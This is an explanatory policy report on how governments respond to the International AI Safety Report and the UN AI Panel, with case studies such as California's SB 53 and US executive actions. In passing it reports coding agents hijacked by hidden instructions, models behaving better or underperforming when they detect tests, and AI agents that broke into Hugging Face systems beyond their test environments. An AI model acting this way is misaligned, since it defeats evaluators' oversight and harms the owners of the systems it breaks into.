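# How governments respond to international scientific assessments of AI, and the pressures on that response

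## The bodies that assess AI and what their reports say

An international scientific assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a report in which appointed experts weigh existing research on AI for governments, without doing new research. Two bodies now produce such assessments. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain and has had editions in 2025 and 2026. The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which published its first report in July 2026. Neither body can oblige a government to do anything, so the effect of their findings depends on how governments respond. Governments also weigh factors other than the science, such as the cost of acting and the rivalry between the United States and China.

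### Assessment, research, advice and regulation

Assessing AI differs from doing research, giving advice or regulating, as a finding about AI coding agents shows. These agents are programs that write and run software with little supervision, and they read a lot of other people's text as they work. In a finding cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), attackers hid instructions in that text and tricked widely used agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Researchers measured that rate. Assessors compare it with other findings on the security of agents, judge how far the findings agree, and tell governments how much confidence the findings deserve. An adviser would also recommend a response, perhaps that ministries keep such agents off their networks. A regulator could ban the agents and fine anyone who used them.

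In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group, to give policy advice. Its final report in 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a standing scientific panel and a global dialogue among governments, and both now exist. The new Panel's role is assessment, and the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel states that it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

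The usual model for this kind of work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. Every five to seven years, volunteer scientists write long reports for the IPCC on the climate, the effects of warming and ways to limit it. They review published research rather than run experiments, and other experts and governments comment on their drafts over several rounds. Governments then approve a short summary for policymakers line by line. The reports must be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, so they may estimate how far a carbon tax would cut emissions but may not recommend adopting one.

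Both AI bodies have adopted that last rule, but not the line-by-line approval. Tony Oweke formerly represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that assessment bodies keep their authority only if they balance governments' need for reports attuned to political realities with scientists' need for freedom from political influence.

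### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the governments that attended asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report, which has an international group of authors. The UK government commissioned the report, and its secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, according to the report's Office of the Chair.

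The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many different tasks, such as the ones behind chatbots and coding agents. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how the report is written. A team of more than 30 people writes it. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and then senior researchers, reviewers from industry and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel review the consolidated draft. The writers consider all the comments and use those they find appropriate. They have full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. The report makes no policy recommendations.

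Governments take part in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* through its Expert Advisory Panel. The 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one representative to the panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The countries include China but not the United States. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The nominees give only technical feedback, so they can point out a misread study but cannot remove a sentence because a minister dislikes it. The same limit applies to the companies that reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report covers.

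The first edition, published in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as the dangers of the most advanced systems. The team limited the second, published in February 2026, to what it calls emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It did so partly because the new UN Panel could cover the other subjects.

A year between editions turned out to be too long, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In October 2025 the team published a first Key Update, a short report on new capabilities and what they implied for risk. A second followed before the 2026 edition and covered how developers and governments manage the risks. The number of companies with a written risk management framework had more than doubled during 2025, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International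 AI Safety Report released*, but how well the frameworks worked in practice was uncertain. Even with the updates there is a lag, since the February 2026 edition rests on evidence published before December 2025.

### The UN Panel

The UN's member states agreed to create a scientific panel on AI in September 2024, as part of an agreement on digital cooperation called the Global Digital Compact. They settled the details on 26 August 2025, when they adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. That resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), still governs the Panel.

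The UN's AI panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their governments or employers. Each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest. An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose the nominees, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Two members are American and two are Chinese, the most the rules allow. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

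At its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the Panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio now leads or co-leads both of the world's main assessments of AI.

The Panel must give the General Assembly one summary report a year, and it can add thematic briefs on single subjects when it sees the need. Its remit is wider than the Safety Report's because it covers the opportunities and broad social impacts of AI as well as the risks. It is narrower in one respect, because the resolution confines the Panel to the non-military domain. This excludes weapons that choose their own targets, and the Panel interprets the limit as also excluding AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons to the extent that they concern the military.

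The Panel is not supposed to prescribe policy, and it mostly keeps to description. But its first report contains the sentence "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is hard to read as anything other than a recommendation. The UN does not review or approve the findings, so nobody was in a position to remove the sentence. Governments have, however, argued over how independent the Panel's members are.

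The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026 and called it preliminary. The members had about three months, one three-day meeting in person and some 60 online meetings to produce it. The haste shows in places, such as a comparison of old and new jobs that starts from 1945 in the executive summary and from 1940 in the body. According to the disclaimer, the report needed only a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. The Panel's first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, followed on 21 September, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In it, the Panel concluded that stopping this one incident gives no assurance that humans can reliably keep AI agents under control. The next annual report is due in time for a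 meeting in New York in May 2027.

The Panel's members hold their seats into 2029, but the General Assembly may decide on the future of the Panel's terms of reference during the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact, scheduled for 2027. The resolution gave the Panel's secretariat no new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to find support within existing resources and invited donations. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, provided the money and help for the first report.

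### From the Panel to the Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to all UN member states and to companies, researchers and civil society. It is meant to help governments discuss cooperation on AI and share what has worked for them, on subjects including safe systems, human rights and the shortage of computing power in poorer countries. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

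The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue so that all governments, including those with no AI experts of their own, have the same evidence at the same time. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue are also to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which feed into the 2027 review of the Compact. Nothing in this process is binding. The Dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce, and on its own it can produce at most a text that governments may later use.

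### What the two reports found

The two reports agree on most of what matters for government action, but that agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had worked independently. Both groups include Bengio, and two UN Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The UN Panel also cites that report as its source for several central claims. The shared findings below are therefore better read as one community's judgement than as two separate confirmations.

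The main warning in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. The clearest numbers behind this warning come from computer security. On CyberGym, a test with 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known flaw in real software, the best models of 2026 succeeded 83.1% of the time, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Their developers judged these models too dangerous for general release and voluntarily limited access to a chosen group of organisations.

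Safeguards have also improved, but not enough. Bengio and colleagues report that harmful output has become harder to get from a model, but users still sometimes get it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks that year. Most of these measures are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. Even willing developers can do little to safeguard open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall these models and users can remove their protections.

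The tone of reports on losing control of AI changed within months. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas. In July, the UN Panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not exist, and that evidence was accumulating of AI agents violating their instructions. Both statements can be true, because current systems may be unable to escape control even if humans have no reliable way to control highly autonomous ones. But a government that read only the first would be much less worried than one that read the second.

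According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. The count leaves out machines whose owners keep them secret. Model development is also concentrated, though less so. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13, and private companies accounted for 91% of the total. So two governments have most of the world's AI development within their borders, and the other 191 members of the UN will mostly be using systems that they cannot build or inspect. AI developers do depend on some companies outside those two countries. ASML, a European firm, has at least 80% of the market for the most advanced chip-making machines, and TSMC, in East Asia,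 similarly dominates production of the chips.

Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and set the thresholds above which they would hold a model back. Some disclosures are mandatory, but government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. The UN Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outside bodies test, and concludes that without something similar for AI, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

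Outside testers would not solve everything, because the tests themselves are unreliable. Models score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, which therefore no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one, and some models have learned the published answers during training. Worse, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and a model that detects a test can behave better than it otherwise would or perform below its ability. Bengio and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release. A government that waits for a test to show the danger may therefore wait too long, a problem that both bodies call the evidence dilemma.

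The reports offer limited help to governments that do want to act. The UN Panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and found that hardly anyone measures whether they work. It says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about their effectiveness, and plans a thematic brief on the subject.

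## What it means for a government to act on an assessment, and what governments have done

Both AI bodies leave policy to governments, so their reports usually contain no instructions for governments to follow. A government acts on an assessment when a finding changes what the government does. For example, a finance ministry might learn from a report that hidden instructions can trick coding agents. It acts on that finding if it then keeps such agents off its payment systems, or if it weighs the danger against the hours the agents save and allows them with extra monitoring. A ministry that had already decided on a ban and only cites the report has not acted on the finding.

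People outside the ministry cannot know what it would have decided without the report. They can see only its public responses, which vary greatly in their value as evidence of the report's influence.

### Five levels of response

A government receives an assessment when it formally takes delivery, for instance by hearing the authors present it or welcoming it in a resolution. It cites the assessment when officials refer to it in a law, strategy or speech. It adopts the assessment's categories when it divides up the problem as the assessors did, for instance by writing separate rules for malicious use of AI and malfunctions. It changes rules or spending when it passes a law, funds an inspectorate or alters what its agencies must do. It changes outcomes when the problem that worried the assessors becomes less severe, for instance when fewer attacks on coding agents succeed.

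Governments often take one of these steps without having taken the earlier ones. Legislators can copy a set of categories from an assessment they never mention. A president can welcome a report warmly without committing any money. A law can change without affecting outcomes, because nobody enforces it or because the companies it covers were already complying. Outcomes can also improve without a new rule if developers fix a flaw for their own reasons.

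The lower levels still matter, because once a government has formally welcomed a finding, other governments can quote it back to them in the next negotiation. This is why some governments fight over wording that doesn't seem to commit them to anything.

### The fight over "welcome" in 2018

The best-known fight of this kind took place at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018. Three years earlier, governments had invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming and how the world could avoid going further. The report, delivered in October 2018, found that staying near 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions to about 45% below 2010 levels by 2030. Governments had approved its summary before they met in Katowice.

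At Katowice, a draft text had the conference "welcome" the report. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States, all large oil producers, wanted the conference only to "note" it. The American delegation was willing to thank the scientists but argued that welcoming the report would mean endorsing it. Small island states, the EU and many others refused to accept "note". The negotiators worked by consensus, so four countries could block the paragraph, and it was dropped. A week later the full conference adopted a decision that welcomed the "timely completion" of the report, rather than the report itself, and invited countries to make use of it.

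The failure to welcome the report made little difference to countries that wanted to use it. In the month the IPCC published it, the British government asked its climate advisers to reconsider the national target in light of the findings. They recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, and Parliament made that law in June 2019. The word "welcome" evidently mattered a good deal to the four objectors, since they spent a plenary session on it. A formal welcome is therefore poor evidence that a government will act on a report, but a refusal can show that a government expects the findings to harm its interests.

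### The attribution problem

It is hard to tell whether a report caused a government to act. If a government receives a report in June and passes a law in September, the law may have resulted from the report, a scandal in July, a coming election or a bill that had been in committee for two years. Assessments make the cause even harder to identify because they contain no new research. A ministry's own staff already have access to everything in them, and may have read the underlying studies before the assessors did.

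Governments tend to commission assessments when they are already thinking of acting, so a report and a law that follows it can both result from the same worry. The governments at Bletchley asked for an evidence base on advanced AI because they were worried about it, and some of them would probably have made rules even without that evidence.

Several kinds of evidence can help show whether an assessment influenced a law, but none is conclusive. A citation in the law's text proves that the drafters knew of the assessment, though they may have cited it to justify a decision they had already made. Categories shared by the law and the assessment are harder to fake, particularly when the wording or order matches, but two groups of experts can reach the same list separately or copy it from a third. Testimony from the people involved is useful when it goes against their interest, but a sponsor's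 claim that experts inspired the bill does not meet that test.

Timing is most useful for ruling out a report's influence, since a report cannot cause an order that came a month before it. The most informative evidence is usually a comparison with what the government had planned before the report. In California, roughly speaking, a bill was about one subject in February, experts reported on another in June, and the bill was about the experts' subject in July, so the report probably had some effect.

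### California's SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill by the state senator Scott Wiener and asked three experts to lead work on a report about sensible guardrails. The resulting group published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. Its account of what AI can do and what might go wrong builds directly on the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio was one of the reviewers of the draft.

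They adopted the Safety Report's three categories of risk. Malicious use covers people who intend harm, such as fraudsters using cloned voices. Malfunctions cover harm that nobody intended, including loss of control. Systemic risks come from wide adoption, such as disruption of the labour market. They also quoted the Safety Report on the evidence dilemma and drew a policy conclusion from it, which the Safety Report's own rules forbid it to do. They argued that when evidence is limited, governments should make rules that produce more of it. Companies should publish how they manage risk, outsiders should be able to test models, employees should be able to raise concerns, and somebody should collect reports of accidents. The group endorsed no particular bill.

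Meanwhile Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53. The February 2025 version mainly protected whistleblowers at AI companies, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and some safety advocates were disappointed that it had no reporting or auditing duties. On 9 July, about three weeks after the experts' final report, Wiener announced amendments that greatly expanded it. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill and so had reason to claim expert support, said the new provisions drew on the experts' recommendations. The legislature's own staff agreed, writing in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The Office of the Governor of California (2025) also pointed to the expert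 report when Newsom signed the law on 29 September.

The wording of the law is even better evidence. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), California legislators credit the working group by name and repeat several of its principles almost word for word. They then warn of catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and give AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Bommasani and colleagues had named the same three dangers in the same order when they summarised which risks the Safety Report considered uncertain but growing. Their list began with large-scale effects on jobs, which the legislators left out. A phrase from an international assessment thus reached a statute through a state report, but without systemic risks, one of the assessment's three categories.

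The law changes the rules for developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about it. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or escape from the developer's control.

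With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models that it uses only internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Legislators acknowledged that most large developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The law made this mandatory and made false statements about the frameworks punishable.

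A government can cite a report, adopt its categories and write much of it into law, yet still leave out one of the parts its authors considered most important. Bommasani and colleagues had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public sharing of information as three key instruments for transparency. The corresponding finding in the law repeats that sentence without the third-party evaluations. The omission was deliberate. According to the Assembly committee, legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns. They had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Large developers must still describe their approach to using outside testers, but they need not hire an auditor.

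The expert report probably changed which bill could become law in 2025, but it did not give Wiener the idea, since his vetoed 2024 bill had asked for more. The governor, who had rejected one AI safety bill, now had a report in favour of reporting duties from experts he had picked himself. The comparison between February and July, the copied wording and the testimony are all evidence of the report's influence.

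The link to the International AI Safety Report is somewhat weaker, because the working group could have based its account of the risks on many other sources instead. For evidence that the dangers had grown during 2025, the group relied mostly on what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published about their own models.

Nobody can yet tell whether the law has changed outcomes. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature an annual summary of incident reports.

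### The European Union and China

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and signing it is voluntary. In its safety chapter, signatories that develop the most capable models commit to assess four dangers in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. All four also appear in the Safety Report.

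An obvious explanation for the overlap is that some of the same people wrote both documents. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission. Bengio chaired the group that worked on technical measures against risk, and one of his vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, had been a lead writer of the first Safety Report. The documents don't show whether the report influenced the code or Bengio influenced both. A government that wants the assessors' advice can hire them, and then it matters much less whether anyone cites the assessment.

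The EU adopted the AI Act in mid-2024, only weeks after an interim version of the Safety Report and more than half a year before the first full edition. The Act's preamble already listed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers of the largest models. The duty to manage these risks therefore had an earlier cause, and the Safety Report can at most have shaped the details of how companies should do it.

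Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaching their duties under the AI Act, although the EU has delayed other parts of the Act. The EU appears to have adopted the assessors' categories, and probably some of their methods, in rules it was going to make anyway.

China is harder to classify. A national standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework is guidance and not directly binding, though Chinese regulators and standards writers draw on it. Even the first version warned that AI could lower the expertise needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that future systems might escape human control. Both are among the main risks covered in the Safety Reports.

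The framework sorts the risks differently from the Safety Report, however. The Safety Report separates malicious use from malfunction, so a model that helps a terrorist and a model that gives bad medical advice would fall into different categories. The Chinese committee instead separated risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application, and the framework's second version added a group of wider social effects that follow from the technology's use.

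A closer match to the Safety Report's categories comes from outside government. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a voluntary framework for developers that divides the risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. The Safety Report's categories are nearly the same, but it doesn't treat loss of control as a separate one.

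Chinese officials worry about many of the same dangers as the assessors, and China nominated a member of the Safety Report's advisory panel. This is some evidence that the government took notice of the report, but it does not show that the state took its categories from it. China's first framework came out before the report's first full edition, so concern about the same research explains the overlap equally well. Agreement about these dangers is still useful common ground between China and the West, whether or not an assessment produced it.

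### Geneva, Paris and Bridgetown

California, the EU and China were acting within their own borders. One would most expect governments to respond to the assessments together at the international meetings of 2026.

The Global Dialogue in Geneva in July was the meeting that governments had designed to receive the UN Panel's work, and the Panel presented its preliminary report there. Governments could do little more than receive it, because they do not negotiate a text at the Dialogue. This has one advantage over Katowice, since a group of four countries cannot hold up the meeting over one verb in a resolution. But it also meant that no government had to say whether it agreed with the findings, including the finding that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems do not exist.

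The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, went further in substance but had far fewer participants. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promised to have models tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. Both promises address gaps that the UN Panel had described in July. But the signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and "where appropriate" lets each company decide when testing is appropriate. Outside testing and incident reports had been standard proposals for years before the Panel existed, so the overlap is weak evidence that the Panel influenced the Call.

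Two weeks later, on 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 participants from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the participants used it to urge governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of poorer countries, propose regional pools of computing chips, and ask for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

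The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, used the occasion to call for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. He also wanted countries to use common terms and comparable evaluations, and to learn from each other's serious accidents.

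All of this closely fits the UN Panel's findings, but it does not amount to a government acting on them. Guterres leads the UN's staff and cannot commit any member state to anything, and his term ends in December 2026. Reports also differ on how much he asked for. Xinhua reports that he urged states to develop the framework within a year, while allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's own news text, says he asked them to begin discussions. Governments that want to do little will presumably prefer the second version.

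Political leaders are paying attention to AI, so a lack of attention is not what limits government action on assessments. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But a leader can raise concerns about AI without citing or reading an assessment of it, and the growth began long before either assessment existed.

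### The hard case of the United States

The United States voted against appointing the UN Panel and nominated nobody to the advisory panel of the 2026 Safety Report. In the same month as the vote, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, spoke at an AI summit in India. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among his themes. Judged only by formal reception, the American response to international assessment would be a clear rejection.

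Yet by the end of September 2026 the same government had adopted two measures against dangers that both assessments describe. It may have been responding to the assessments without wanting to admit it.

President Donald Trump signed the earlier measure, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to strengthen their own computer defences and to work with industry to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. It also directs them to devise a secret test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.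 Under one clause, the scheme cannot be read as authorising any compulsory licence or approval.

The order cites neither assessment. The UN Panel's report appeared a month after the order, too late to influence it. The Safety Report of February 2026 came out in time and warned about AI and hacking, but the order's categories suggest that its drafters didn't work from that report either. The Safety Report covers biological weapons and loss of control as well as cyberattacks, while under the order a model's hacking ability alone decides whether the scheme covers it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, meaning making systems behave as people want, to AI security, meaning protection from threats such as cyberattacks.

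Anthropic's new model, Mythos, is a much more likely cause of the order. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos was extraordinarily good at finding flaws in computer networks, and it limited access to a small group of organisations. Senior officials, including the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive that month and discussed the model. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Mythos led the administration to speed up AI policy work already under way, and it mentions neither assessment. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, also trace the order to new models with strong hacking abilities.

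The idea of giving the government an early look at models was also in circulation before the order. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already joined that programme. The Congressional Research Service also found that some of the order's tasks resemble those in a 2023 order by President Joe Biden, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. No scientific finding prompted the best-documented change between drafts, which cut the access period from 90 days to 30 after Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks objected to the longer period.

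The order only partly addresses the problem the assessors describe, because under a voluntary scheme developers still choose what government experts see. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked what the government would do with a model after getting it 30 days early, and the order does not settle that question. The order also changed what agencies must do without giving them new money to do it. The administration had options other than a voluntary scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

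The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, looks more like something the assessors might have inspired. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with the president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

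- The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, including in hacking, biology and chemistry, and for signs that they are not aligned with what people want.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

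This time, scientific assessments could have influenced the accord, given its timing and content. In July, the UN Panel had pointed to the lack of outside testing, and it published its brief on loss of control eight days before the signing. The accord covers biological and chemical dangers, which the June order left out of its test for covered models, and it calls for the external checks that California's legislators had dropped.

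But the rival explanation is again stronger. The signatories promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects that promise with a run of disclosures that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached beyond their test environments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, likewise presents the accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. The Panel's September brief also responded to one of these incidents, the Hugging Face break-in. The brief and the accord are therefore similar at least partly because both responded to the same events.

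The accord also changed no rules. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, though the text says that laws may eventually make sense. The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to hold a first board review. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

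The assessments could still have influenced these measures indirectly. Several of the companies that signed the accord had also reviewed drafts of the Safety Report, and their safety staff know its contents well. Officials may have read it too, and in this administration they would have had little reason to say so. But none of this is evidence of influence, and everything documented about the two measures points to company disclosures and accidents.

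A government's reasons for acting hardly affect the safety of a given network this year, but they matter a lot for what to expect next. A government that reacts to disclosures and accidents depends on companies to disclose and on the first accidents being small. The June order followed from Anthropic's decision to make public what Mythos could do, and a less forthcoming developer might have kept quiet. Assessors are supposed to reduce that dependence by warning governments before the event, but the American government has not yet visibly used them for that on AI.

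### Where each case stands

The table lists what governments and companies did separately from the highest level of response that the evidence links to an assessment. "None shown" means a link is possible but no citation, testimony or change of plan supports it.

| Case | What happened | Highest supported level | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | New legal duties for large developers | Changes rules, through a state report that built on the Safety Report | Wiener's earlier bill; companies' existing practice |
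| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Detailed guidance on duties under the AI Act | Adopts categories | The Act came before the first full Safety Report |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework (2024 and 2025) | Guidance on many of the same dangers, in different categories | Receives, through China's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel | Separate concern about the same research |
| Geneva Dialogue (July 2026) | The UN Panel presented its report to governments | Receives | None needed; governments designed the meeting for this |
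| Paris Call (November 2026) | Voluntary promises on testing and incident alerts | None shown | Proposals older than the UN Panel |
| Bridgetown summit (November 2026) | Appeals for investment and for a global framework | None shown | Long-growing concern about AI; demand for AI capacity in poorer countries |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | New tasks for US agencies; voluntary early access to models | None shown | Anthropic's disclosure of what Mythos could do |
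| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary company controls and audits, with dates added in December | None shown | A run of incidents at the companies that signed |

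## Who controls the text: scientific independence and government approval

In October 2018 governments went through the summary of the IPCC's 1.5°C report sentence by sentence before the IPCC published it. No government has approved any of the text of either AI assessment. Governments that share control of a text can weaken it, but if they have no control, they can say they never agreed to it.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

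The usual terms for this trade-off come from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003). *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* compared efforts to put science to practical use, such as forecasting El Niño for Pacific islands and managing the aquifer under the American Great Plains. It argued that people act on scientific information when they see it as credible, salient and legitimate. Information is credible if the evidence and arguments are scientifically sound. It is salient if it bears on a decision somebody has to make and arrives in time. It is legitimate if the people who produced it were fair and unbiased, and respected the differing values and interests of those affected.

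Credibility, salience and legitimacy are perceptions, so they vary with the audience. A security researcher may find the UN Panel's figures on hijacked coding agents credible because she knows the tests behind them. A ministry about to buy such agents will find the figures salient. A government that had no say in who sits on the Panel may consider the assessment illegitimate, however good the figures are.

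Mitchell, Clark and colleagues (2006) tested these ideas on a wider set of cases in *Global Environmental Assessments*, a book from a research project based at Harvard. They concluded that assessments gain influence mainly through the process in which scientists, officials and others work out the findings together, and much less through the printed report. In the same book, Frank Biermann writes that few Indian experts had taken part in the early IPCC reports, and that Indian scientists and officials doubted conclusions that Western governments considered settled. The IPCC later recruited more authors from developing countries, which mainly changed who had checked the science.

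Cash and colleagues also found that raising one of these qualities often lowers another. If officials help with the drafting, the report is more likely to answer their questions, but outsiders will suspect them of distorting the science. If a panel recruits only the most cited researchers, most of them will come from a few rich countries, and everyone else will see the panel as a closed group. The UN Panel can make a thematic brief salient by publishing it within weeks of an incident, but Oweke points out in his Council on Foreign Relations article that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

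### How governments approve an IPCC summary

Governments are involved in an IPCC report from the beginning, and the famous line-by-line session comes near the end.

1. **Outline.** Experts draft an outline, and governments agree on it in a plenary session. A topic that governments strike at this point may never reach the authors.
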